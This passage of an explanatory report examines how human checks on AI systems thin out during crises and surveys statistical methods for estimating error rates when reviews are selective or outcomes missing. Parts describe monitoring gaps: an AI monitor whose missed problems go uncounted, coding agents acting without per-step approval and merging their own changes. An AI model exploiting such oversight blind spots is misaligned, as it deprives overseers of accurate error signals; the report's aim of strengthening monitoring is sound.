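This shows that, almost immediately, people asked for checks and Grok had at least some professional work to draw on. It doesn't show that a larger share of Grok's answers got checked. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X had its busiest day ever on 1 March and broke the record again on 2 March. If answers increased faster than corrections, the share of answers checked fell even though there were more corrections than usual. ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, including accurate ones, so its figures can't show whether this happened.

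Volunteers' feedback on X had already been shrinking for another reason. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than projected. Users may have started asking Grok instead. If so, Grok reduced the number of the kind of human corrections that improved its answers about the airport video. AI systems now write some of the notes too, and their share of notes rated helpful rose from 11 percent in December to about 18 percent in early January.

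None of these studies counted ratings or complaints to a chatbot's developer before, during and after a crisis. Outsiders couldn't easily do so because the companies hold the data. NPR (2025) reported that the companies hadn't even shared how often people use chatbots for current events. Facebook's loss of appeals in 2020 and the drop in English hospitals' reports of harmless incidents make a similar fall in chatbot feedback plausible. But a thumbs-down takes a second and needs no staff to receive it, so a shortage of reviewers would reduce the number of ratings investigated rather than the number submitted.

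### How much of an agent's work do people check?

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as editing code or updating customer records, by sending commands called tool calls to other software. Its errors can do damage before anyone reads its output. The software company Cosmic reports that, in Anthropic's research, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible.

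The 73 percent figure doesn't measure how often people review an agent's work, because a person who could stop an agent hasn't necessarily checked what it did. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Code that a project accepts hasn't necessarily been reviewed either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* finds that projects merged 91.5 percent of Claude Code's proposed changes, but warns that a high merge rate with few human reviews means the agent merged its own work.

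OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the model covered 99.9 percent of the traffic, but that people saw only the interactions it flagged. The reviewers could therefore count its false alarms but not the problems it missed.

These figures don't separate ordinary days from emergencies. An engineer trying to restore a failed service might approve an agent's commands without reading them, or might take over the work because the stakes are high.

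A technical failure could also stop the monitoring itself. If a chatbot and its logs depend on the same servers, an outage may stop both, which does little harm to the error statistics because the chatbot isn't answering anyone. A partial failure, in which the model keeps working but the logging stops, would be worse. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners already find it hard to collect logs from systems spread across many machines, so they might not notice the gap quickly. If heavy traffic caused the failure, the missing hours would be the busiest ones, and an error rate calculated from the remaining logs would leave out many of the people who used the system then. These risks are inferred from how such systems work, and none of the figures above comes from an outage.

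## Can statistics correct for outcomes that were never recorded?

Statisticians have several ways to estimate an error rate from an unrepresentative set of checks. All of them rely on an assumption about the unchecked cases, and a crisis can make that assumption false. The crisis month with 10,000 outputs is a convenient test of these methods because its true error rate is known. It is 30 percent, but the dashboard shows 9.7 percent.

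### Weighting each check by its probability

Inverse probability weighting lets each checked output stand for similar outputs that nobody checked. An output with a 1 in 20 chance of a check counts as 20 outputs. In the crisis month, reviewers checked 5 percent of the wrong outputs and 20 percent of the right ones. Each of the 150 errors they found therefore counts 20 times, and each of the 1,400 right outputs counts 5 times:

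150 × 20 / (150 × 20 + 1,400 × 5) = 3,000 / 10,000 = 30 percent

The result is exactly right, but no overseer could have calculated those weights. Knowing that reviewers checked 5 percent of the wrong outputs requires knowing how many outputs were wrong, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

An analyst might use the review rate from before the crisis, when reviewers checked half of all outputs. Each check from the crisis month then counts twice, which gives an estimate of 300 errors in 3,100 outputs, or 9.7 percent. But the system produced 10,000 outputs that month, not 3,100. The analyst can correct the total by using the overall review rate for the crisis month, 15.5 percent, but the estimate is still 9.7 percent because every check still has the same weight.

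Weighting works if the log contains whatever led reviewers to skip the wrong outputs. For example, it works if they skipped hard cases and the log marks which cases were hard.

| Outputs | Number | Wrong | Checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3,250 | 2,550 | 65 | 51 |
| Easy | 6,750 | 450 | 1,485 | 99 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,550 | 150 |

The totals are the same as before, but the analyst can now see from the log that reviewers checked 2 percent of the hard outputs and 22 percent of the easy ones. Each error found among the hard outputs therefore counts 50 times, and each one found among the easy outputs counts about 4.5 times. This gives an estimated total of 2,550 + 450 = 3,000 errors.

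This estimate is less precise than the uncorrected one because 65 checks have to represent 3,250 hard outputs. Its margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the misleading 9.7 percent. If reviewers had checked only two or three hard outputs, the estimate would depend almost entirely on those few, and if they had checked none, no weighting could correct for the gap. Weighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of being checked, a condition statisticians call positivity. An overwhelmed review team could easily violate it by no longer checking a whole category of work.

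### Adding a model that predicts the errors

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts how likely each output is to be wrong:

estimate = average predicted error + average of [(checked / chance of a check) × (error − predicted error)]

Both averages cover all 10,000 outputs, and "checked" is 1 for a checked output and 0 for any other. The second average uses the reviewers' findings to correct the predictions.

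Suppose the analyst's model correctly predicts a 6.7 percent error rate for easy outputs but predicts only 40 percent for hard ones. Its average prediction is 17.5 percent. The 65 checked hard outputs contained 51 errors, 25 more than the model predicted. Each of those 25 counts 50 times, which adds 1,250 errors, or 12.5 percentage points, and brings the estimate to 30 percent.

The method also works when the weights are wrong but the predictions are right. The errors that reviewers find then match the predictions on average, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The analyst therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. If both are wrong, because the predictions for hard outputs are too low and the analyst gives every check the same weight, the estimate is 19.1 percent.

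However, both models can use only what the log contains. If the log doesn't mark hard cases, the prediction model learns an error rate of 9.7 percent from the checked outputs, and the weights leave the estimate at 9.7 percent. Doubly robust estimation protects against a badly built model, but it can't correct for an unrecorded reason for skipping checks.

The same is true of prediction-powered inference, a related method that can reduce the cost of evaluating language models. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain how it works. A model grades every output, people check a few, and the analyst corrects the average grade:

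estimate = average grade of all outputs + average of (human verdict − grade) among checked outputs

If people check a random selection of outputs, inaccurate grades make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The crisis checks were not random. Suppose the grader flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones, and 30 percent of all outputs are wrong. It then flags 31 percent of all outputs. Among the checked outputs, it flags 16.8 percent, while reviewers find 9.7 percent wrong. The analyst concludes that the grader overstates the error rate by 7.1 points and reports a corrected rate of 23.9 percent. This is much closer to the true rate than 9.7 percent is, but still too low. The grader overstates the rate by only one point across all outputs, and by more among the checked outputs because a larger share of them are right.

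Song and colleagues compared several versions of the method on housing data with known true prices. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every version gave biased estimates, and so did an analysis of the recorded prices alone. They also warn against using the same labels to train the grader and to correct it, because the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow. Overseers may be especially tempted to do this in a crisis, when labels are scarce.

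### Showing how the answer depends on the bias

An analyst who can't rule out an unrecorded reason for skipping checks can show how much it would matter. This is called sensitivity analysis. Let k be the review rate of wrong outputs divided by the review rate of right ones. For the crisis month,

error rate = (150 / k) / (150 / k + 1,400)

| k | Share of wrong outputs checked | Share of right outputs checked | Error rate |
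|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| 1/2 | 8.5% | 17% | 17.6% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| 1/8 | 3.25% | 26% | 46% |

Every row fits the records equally well, so the analyst has to justify a range for k on other grounds. This is worthwhile because limiting k quickly narrows the range of possible error rates. With no assumption about k, the worst-case bounds on the error rate are 1.5 and 86 percent. If k lies between 1/4 and 1, the error rate lies between 9.7 and 30 percent.

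Sometimes knowing the direction of the bias is enough to put useful limits on the missing numbers. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) estimated how many people had COVID-19 in Illinois, New York and Italy in March and April 2020, when only a small, unrepresentative group had taken a test. Stoye's weakest assumption was that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as uninfected people. He also assumed that a test detected between 70 and 95 percent of infections. These assumptions put an upper limit on the number of infections, and therefore a lower limit on the share of infected people who died. By mid-April, that lower limit for Italy was well above the fatality rate of influenza, contrary to speculation at the time.

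For the AI system, the bias is in the opposite direction. If the analyst knows only that reviewers checked wrong outputs no more often than right ones, the error rate is at least 9.7 percent. Stoye's measure also differs slightly from k because it compares the odds of being tested rather than the probabilities. In the crisis month, k is 0.25 and the corresponding odds ratio is 0.21.

Stoye also shows that an analyst can assume the answer by accident. The economists Manski and Molinari had analysed the same data on the assumption that between 60 and 90 percent of negative test results were correct. This means that up to 40 percent of people with a negative result might be infected, so their upper bound on infections could never fall below 40 percent of the population, even if every test came back negative. Similarly, if an overseer assumed that between 10 and 40 percent of unchecked outputs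 were wrong, that assumption would largely determine the estimated error rate before anyone looked at the checks, because unchecked outputs make up 84.5 percent of the total. Assuming a range for k does not predetermine the error rate in this way.

The selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only after a certain decision, calls for the same kind of analysis. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) bounds a model's performance by assuming a limit on how far cases without outcomes can differ from recorded cases with the same characteristics. It recommends that researchers base the limit on knowledge of the field. For example, if overseers accept that unchecked outputs are between one and four times as likely to be wrong as checked ones, the error rate in the crisis month is between 9.7 and 34 percent.

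Clinical trial researchers have some experience with choosing such limits, because patients in poor health are more likely to drop out. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes two approaches. One is to ask experts for the most likely value and how unsure they are of it. The experts can be anyone who understands why data are missing, including clinicians and patients. The other approach is to find the tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes, and ask experts whether it is plausible.

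Suppose the overseers would switch the system off at an error rate of 20 percent. Setting the formula equal to 0.20 gives k = 0.43, so they should switch it off if reviewers checked wrong outputs less than 43 percent as often as right ones. If k is below 0.96, the error rate has risen above its old level of 10 percent. Even a slight tendency to skip wrong outputs would therefore mean that errors had increased, so the overseers should not take the flat dashboard as evidence that the error rate has not risen.

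The reviewers are the obvious experts to ask because they can say which cases they put off and why, though they can't know how many of those were wrong. It would also help to compare with outcomes that arrive late, or with earlier months in which someone later checked every case, as long as the reviewers were working in a similar way.

Preparing early also helps. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* (Mason, Gomes and colleagues, 2017) identifies a lack of practical tools as a major barrier to asking experts, and presents one. *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* (Mason, Grieve and colleagues, 2020) reports that few published trials plan this work in advance. An overseer who agrees on a range for k before a crisis can't choose a convenient one afterwards, but the agreed range may be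 too narrow if the crisis changes reviewers' habits in unexpected ways.

### Estimating the bias with a selection model

Statisticians can use a selection model to try to estimate the bias from the data. This requires a variable that affects whether someone checks a case but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, applied such models to household surveys of 142,706 people aged 15 to 49 in seven African countries. Of these people, 84.1 percent gave blood for an HIV test. People who know or suspect that they have HIV may be more likely to refuse, so the results are probably missing not at random.

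The model has two equations:

willingness to take the test = effects of recorded characteristics + effect of the interviewer + u

risk of HIV = effects of recorded characteristics + e

Here u and e stand for all unrecorded factors. If people with an unusually high e tend to have an unusually low u, those who refuse are more likely to have HIV than their recorded characteristics suggest. The model estimates this relationship along with its other parameters.

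Differences between interviewers make it possible to correct HIV prevalence estimates for people who declined the test. Some interviewers persuaded nearly everyone to take it and others only about 60 percent, but an interviewer's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether someone has HIV. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* adds that the survey's design probably determines which interviewer visits whom, so the assignment should be unrelated to people's characteristics.

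Reviewers of an AI system could play the same part. Suppose a rota randomly assigns outputs to two reviewers. One checks 20 percent of her queue and finds that 8 percent of those are wrong. The other checks 60 percent of his and finds 16 percent wrong. He presumably reaches cases that she skips, and those cases are wrong more often. A straight line through the two points gives an error rate of 24 percent at full coverage. But nobody has checked more than 60 percent of a queue, so the estimate depends on what shape the analyst assumes for the line. Palma and colleagues tried 19 shapes for the relationship between u and e and chose the one that fitted best.

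Their results for men in four of the countries show how much the choice of method can matter.

| Country | Men tested | No correction | Weighting | Multiple imputation | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 92.1% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Tanzania | 84.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Lesotho | 76.7% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 24.3% |
| Malawi | 69.8% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 16.5% | 9.2% |

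In Uganda, where few men refused, the methods roughly agree. In Tanzania, the selection model's estimate is twice the weighted one. In Malawi, those two estimates are close, but multiple imputation, which assumes that results are missing at random, gives a much higher figure. Nobody knows the true rates, so the surveys can't show which method was right.

There is also reason to be careful with the Tanzanian figure. If people with HIV refuse more often, interviewers who persuade more people should find more HIV among those they test. Palma and colleagues found this relationship to be significant in Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but not in Tanzania. The doubling in Tanzania may therefore come more from the assumed shape than from differences between interviewers.

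Where decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, decision-makers differ in how they decide, as when one lender approves more applicants than another. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses these differences to evaluate a model without filling in every missing outcome.

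In a crisis, cases may no longer be assigned at random. If a manager sends the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer, who also checks the most, that reviewer will find more errors even if nobody skips wrong outputs. In the selection model, the effect of the manager's decision would then appear as bias in the checks.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

Overseers may need to know only whether a model has become less reliable, not its exact error rate. Feng and colleagues developed a method for detecting such a change when treatment alters the outcome a model predicts. A revised version followed in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024).

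Extra treatment can prevent the predicted outcome, so the method uses only patients who received standard care. These patients are disproportionately low-risk, and the mix can shift as doctors' trust in the model changes.

Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of septic shock. Doctors give only standard care to 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent and 500 with a predicted risk of 50 percent. If the predictions are accurate, 350 of the 1,500 go into shock, or 23 percent. Later the doctors trust the model more and leave only 100 of the high-risk patients on standard care. Now 150 of 1,100 go into shock, or 14 percent. The overall rate has dropped, although the model, the disease, and the rate within each risk group have not changed.

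Feng and colleagues monitor the outcome at each level of predicted risk. One could also weight the untreated patients to represent all patients, but the weights become extreme when doctors follow the model closely. In a simulation where doctors treated nearly everyone with a high predicted risk, a method that used the exact weights never detected the model's deterioration.

Monitoring by risk level is valid if either of the two conditions mentioned earlier holds. Feng and colleagues define both precisely. Let Y(0) be the outcome a patient would have under standard care, let A be 1 if the patient gets extra treatment and 0 otherwise, and let q be the predicted risk.

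*Conditional exchangeability* means that among patients with the same predicted risk, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it:

P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | q)

This holds if doctors decide based only on the prediction. It also holds if they use other recorded information, as long as the analyst compares patients who match on that information too. This condition resembles the assumption that labels are missing at random, and it fails if doctors respond to something that isn't recorded. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* raises this problem for predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. If they base that decision on things only bedside staff can see, the assumptions needed to fill in the missing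 outcome are hard to justify.

*Time-constant selection bias* allows doctors to use unrecorded information, but requires the resulting gap to stay the same:

P(Y(0) = 1 | q) − P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 0) = h(q) at all times

Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, 30 percent would go into shock under standard care. Doctors spot and treat some of the worst cases, so only 20 percent of the untreated patients go into shock. If the rate for the whole group rises to 45 percent and the gap stays at 10 points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 35 percent. That rate is still 10 points too low, but its 15-point increase matches the increase for the whole group.

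Feng and colleagues give an example in which this condition holds. A doctor makes a tentative decision based on something unrecorded, such as a biomarker. A decision to treat stands, but if she decides against treatment, the model's prediction may change her mind. The share of patients who get treatment can vary over time, as long as the way she uses the biomarker and the biomarker's effect on risk stay the same.

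### The alarm and the nausea study

The alarm keeps a running total, which statisticians call a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each untreated patient, it adds the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the risk expected from earlier patients with similar predictions. If ten patients each have an expected risk of 30 percent and six of them have the outcome, the total rises by 6 − 3 = 3. The differences roughly cancel out if the model remains as reliable as it was at the start, but the total keeps growing if risk has increased.

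Nobody knows in advance when a change will happen, so the method calculates the total from every possible starting point and uses the largest. This keeps a long quiet period from masking a recent change. The method sets the alarm limit by simulating many series of outcomes in which the model's reliability never changes, then choosing a limit that only a certain share of them, such as 10 percent, will ever cross. It updates the limit as patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients may change.

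The researchers tested the alarm on records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on operations from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery from patients' sex, age, smoking, blood tests and the anaesthetist's grade of their health. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. They used the next 200 patients as the baseline and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20 percent chance of a false alarm.

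The alarm went off in late 2020. The total had started rising in May, so the method took about half a year to confirm a change that probably began early in the pandemic. The researchers suggest the cause may have been a different mix of surgical patients, the effects of the virus on people's health, or a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs.

Feng and colleagues assumed conditional exchangeability, meaning that once the prediction was known, doctors' reasons for giving the drugs were unrelated to a patient's true risk. If the new policy changed which patients received two drugs, that assumption may have failed, and the untreated patients could have become different while the model stayed just as reliable. The alarm shows that something changed among untreated patients, but not that the model got worse for everyone.

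In another test, the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40 percent of the data for retraining and 60 percent for monitoring. No alarm went off, and the AUC improved from 0.54 to 0.59 in the published version, or from 0.59 to 0.63 in the preprint. Either way, the model ranked patients by risk not much better than chance.

This result is weaker evidence for retraining than it seems. Only 60 percent of patients were available for monitoring, so collecting 200 for the baseline took longer. Monitoring didn't start until October 2020, and the baseline included patients from the first months of the pandemic. The test of the fixed model compared pandemic patients with earlier ones, while the test of the retrained model compared later pandemic patients with a mix of pre-pandemic and early pandemic patients. Retraining may well have kept the model calibrated, but the two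 tests can't be compared fairly.

### When the crisis also changes the selection

The crisis month violates the condition that selection bias stay constant, because the gap between the true and observed error rates grows from zero to 20.3 percentage points. With a CUSUM alarm set to a baseline of 10 percent, the expected number of errors in the 1,550 checks would be 155. Reviewers found 150, so the alarm's running total would fall slightly and the alarm would not go off, even though the true error rate tripled.

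Keeping the reviewers' habits constant would not satisfy the condition either. In the earlier variant where they always check wrong outputs a quarter as often as right ones, k stays the same, but the gap still grows from 7.3 to 20.3 points. The alarm would still work, because there would be 150 errors instead of the expected 42 or so, but the increase would appear to be 7 points when it was actually 20.

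Feng and colleagues tested how well their method works when the selection changes. In a simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor in a way that concealed some of the model's deterioration. When this change coincided with the deterioration, the method's power to detect it dropped by 30 percent. The researchers consider this timing unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model started to fail.

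In a crisis, however, the same event could make a model less accurate and change whom doctors treat. The arrival of COVID-19 patients could do both in the same week, without anyone knowing that the model had failed. The loss could also be greater than 30 percent, since the simulation tested only one amount of concealment.

Where it is ethical, randomising who gets treatment would remove the need for either condition, and the analyst would know the weights exactly. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, with an early follow-up appointment as the treatment. Randomising sped up detection of changes that affected patients who had the appointment, but slowed detection of changes that affected patients who didn't. This was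 because more patients went without the appointment when doctors decided, so ordinary data contained more evidence about that group.

### When the patients change as well

Often a crisis changes both which outcomes people record and which cases the model sees. Ulichney and Coston combine corrections for the two problems. Their aim is to estimate how a model will perform in a new setting before anyone has outcomes from there:

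error in the new setting = average over the old setting of [(share of such cases in the new setting / share in the old) × (checked / chance of a check) × error]

The hard and easy outputs show why both corrections are necessary. Hard cases make up 32.5 percent of outputs in the crisis month. If a second team uses the same system but half of its cases are hard, its error rate should be about 42.6 percent.

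| Correction | Estimated error rate for the second team |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7% |
| For the different mix of cases only | 12.6% |
| For the selective checks only | 30% |
| For both | 42.6% |

Ulichney and Coston's full method is doubly robust, so it also includes a model that predicts the errors. They tested it on more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals where patients' age or ethnicity differed. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and they made older patients' outcomes less likely to appear in the data. The full method had the smallest bias at all three hospitals, though methods that made only one correction sometimes had a similar total error.

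Another experiment used real blood test results, which existed only when a doctor had ordered the test. For a marker of heart strain, correcting only for selective testing gave a much lower error at two of the hospitals than the combined method did. Nobody knows what the unordered tests would have found, so the experiment shows that the choice of correction matters but not which estimate is closest to the truth.

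Early in a crisis, a hospital could use the method to estimate the model's error without waiting for new outcomes. It would take labels from before the crisis and compare the new patients with the earlier ones. Besides the assumptions about which outcomes people record, this would require that the new patients resemble at least some of the earlier ones, and that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of the outcome as before.

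Ulichney and Coston simulated violations of their assumptions. When an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether anyone recorded it, every method they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when the relation between characteristics and outcomes changed. COVID-19 changed what a fever meant for a patient's risk of sepsis, so weighting labels from 2019 could not have shown how many more mistakes a sepsis model was making as a result.

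## Can a failing model be detected without any outcomes?

Every correction for missing outcomes requires some outcomes, and in the first weeks of a crisis there may be none from the new conditions. Overseers still have every input the model received and every output it gave. Several methods compare these with labelled data from before the crisis to find signs of failure without new outcomes. They can detect some failures within days, but not failures that leave the inputs and outputs looking as they did before.

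### Testing for changed inputs

The simplest method checks whether new inputs still resemble old ones. Dolin and colleagues frame this as a test of the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution:

P_old(X) = P_new(X)

The analyst calculates how far two samples differ and raises an alarm if the difference is above a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, can compare patients' ages. For each age, it compares the share of patients that age or younger in the two periods, and it uses the largest gap. Suppose the largest gap is at age 60, with 40 percent of last year's patients that age or younger and 25 percent of this month's. With 1,000 patients in each period, the limit is about 6 points, so the 15-point gap raises an alarm. With 100 in each, the limit is about 19 points, so there is no alarm. With 100,000 in each, the limit is about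 0.6 points, so a large hospital system would get alarms about differences too small to matter.

A large change in inputs can be harmless. Suppose the model is right for 90 percent of patients over 60 and 90 percent of younger ones. The share of older patients has risen from 60 to 75 percent, which sets off the alarm, but the model is still right for 90 percent of all patients. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) points out that changes in inputs often have little effect on performance, and that their size does not show how much performance has changed or in which direction.

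Leest and colleagues' survey of monitoring research gives the example of a website where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. Three different causes could set off the same alarm. An advertising campaign may be temporarily drawing in older shoppers, in which case the engineers can wait. A rival's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining, or a fault may have corrupted the data.

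Dolin and colleagues test for a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome, by comparing inputs and outcomes jointly, which requires new labels.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability that each output is correct. If these probabilities are accurate, their average is the model's expected accuracy. For example, a model that is 95 percent confident in each of 100 outputs and 75 percent confident in each of another 100 should get about 170 of the 200 right. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that this simple average often beats more complex estimates, but the best choice depends heavily on the case.

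Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) account for this by using a confidence threshold to estimate accuracy. Suppose the model got 850 of 1,000 labelled old cases right. The analyst finds the confidence level that 850 of the 1,000 cases exceed, say 72 percent. If only 780 of 1,000 new cases exceed 72 percent, the estimated accuracy is 78 percent. In tests on images and text, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

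Białek and colleagues instead recalibrate the model's confidence for the new mix of cases. They train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then give each old case a weight:

weight = (number of old cases / number of new cases) × h / (1 − h)

Here h is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a case is new. If there are as many old cases as new ones, an old case with an h of 0.75 counts three times. The analyst uses the weighted old cases to recalibrate the model's scores for the new mix, then applies the correction to each new case. If a flagged patient has a corrected risk of 80 percent, the flag counts as 0.8 of a correct output. The average of these values over all new cases is the estimated accuracy. Its error is at most the average error in the corrected probabilities.

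The method was tested on 959 combinations of models and US census datasets. On average, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from the measured accuracy by 0.97 standard errors, compared with 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. Random variation alone would produce a difference of about 0.8. The data came from 2015 to 2018, so the test covered ordinary changes but no crisis.

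Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) combined several confidence scores and calibrated them separately for each class. In image classification, their estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. A 15.8-point error could hide a drop in sensitivity like the one at the Pennsylvania cancer clinics.

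Li and colleagues designed their method for changes such as a new scanner, and advise against relying on it when the patients have changed. Kinds of case that were missing from the training data are especially difficult. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), an image classifier's probabilities were accurate until objects of a new type began to appear. *VX-One* (2026) describes a system for sorting network traffic that was exposed to a type of attack that was not in its training data. The true share of attacks was 55.5 percent, but methods that estimate it from the model's outputs put it at 4 percent or less. The system had high confidence in its wrong classifications, so its confidence could not be used to detect the failure.

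### Comparing models that fit the old data equally well

Many models can fit the same old data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the old data may not determine the answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this disagreement in a three-step method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

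1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The average gives the model's official prediction, and random draws give alternative ones.
2. Take a batch of old cases that the network has not seen, without their labels. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, calculate how often each differs from the official predictions, and record the largest share. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
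3. Do the same for an equally large batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the largest disagreement is among the top 10 percent of those recorded for old batches.

Suppose the largest disagreement in batches of 50 old cases exceeds 12 cases only 10 percent of the time. If it reaches 17 in a new batch, the alarm goes off. Once the old batches have been tested, the hospital no longer needs the training data, which helps protect patients' privacy.

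Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M. If disagreement has not risen, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen 10 percent plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training data grow. If it has risen, the number of new cases needed to detect this is roughly proportional to

1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between any alternative model and the deployed one, and ε is the deployed model's error rate on old data. With an error rate of 5 percent, a rise of 30 points takes about a quarter as many cases to detect as a rise of 20 points. There is an exception. If the alternatives that disagree most on old data do so at least as much as any do on new data, D3M detects the problem about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases it gets.

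These guarantees concern disagreement, and the link from disagreement to error is weak. To link the two, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, and they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how far the input distribution has moved. But an inequality in the same proof implies that disagreement cannot rise by more than κ, so no change in inputs can meet this condition. An alarm therefore shows that the old data no longer determine the answers, which is a good reason to check the model even though it may still be right.

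The experiments are more encouraging. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected a known drop in performance.

| New cases in the batch | Heart disease at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Lymph node images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

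With small batches, results varied widely between training runs. On heart disease data with batches of 50 cases, a simpler test that trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones detected the change 98 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rate, apparently on the same changes they then reported, which a hospital cannot do for a crisis that has not happened yet.

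They also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and monitored it in six-month periods through the end of 2021. The share of patients who died rose from 3.5 percent in late 2019 to 4.5 percent in early 2020, but the model's performance hardly dropped and D3M raised few alarms. This is evidence that D3M can avoid raising many alarms when a change does little harm, although six-month figures could hide a few weeks of poor performance.

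To create a real failure, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85. D3M and the other methods all detected this. But 0.8 percent of the younger group died, compared with 7.8 percent of the older group, and simply checking the patients' ages would have revealed the change.

### Replaying the change on old data

The same change in a model's inputs can come from a change in people's behavior or from an error in the software that records it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people listen less, and people who listen less are more likely to leave. It may also drop because the software fails to match some users to their listening history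 and enters zero, but those users are no more likely to leave than before.

A method that assumes the wrong cause for a change in the data can do worse than no method. Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Reweighting old cases assumes that the people have changed. Matching each new case to similar old ones and copying their outcomes assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

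| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Half the histories were missing | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Their own method reproduces both changes on old data with known outcomes. The analyst uses the software's logs to find out what went wrong, for example that half the histories are missing. The analyst then replaces the histories of the same share of old users with zeros, and reweights the old users to match the new ones on characteristics the fault did not affect, such as age. Finally, the analyst runs the model on this altered data and compares its outputs with the known outcomes to estimate its current performance. Repeating the calculation with one fault undone shows how much a repair would help.

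On twelve public datasets with simulated gaps, the estimated accuracy was off by 1.70 points on average, compared with 2.55 for reweighting alone and 3.38 for assuming no change. These tests assumed engineers had correctly identified every fault. The errors grew when Leest and colleagues left some faults unidentified.

They also followed the streaming model over twelve weeks in which outcomes arrived after 37 days. The method picked out useful repairs. In week 6, for example, a failure that affected many users turned out to matter little. But it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. None of the simulated faults caused that drop, and the reweighting did not reproduce it. Overseers would need to catch this kind of sudden change in people's behaviour during a crisis.

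### A drop that no input can reveal

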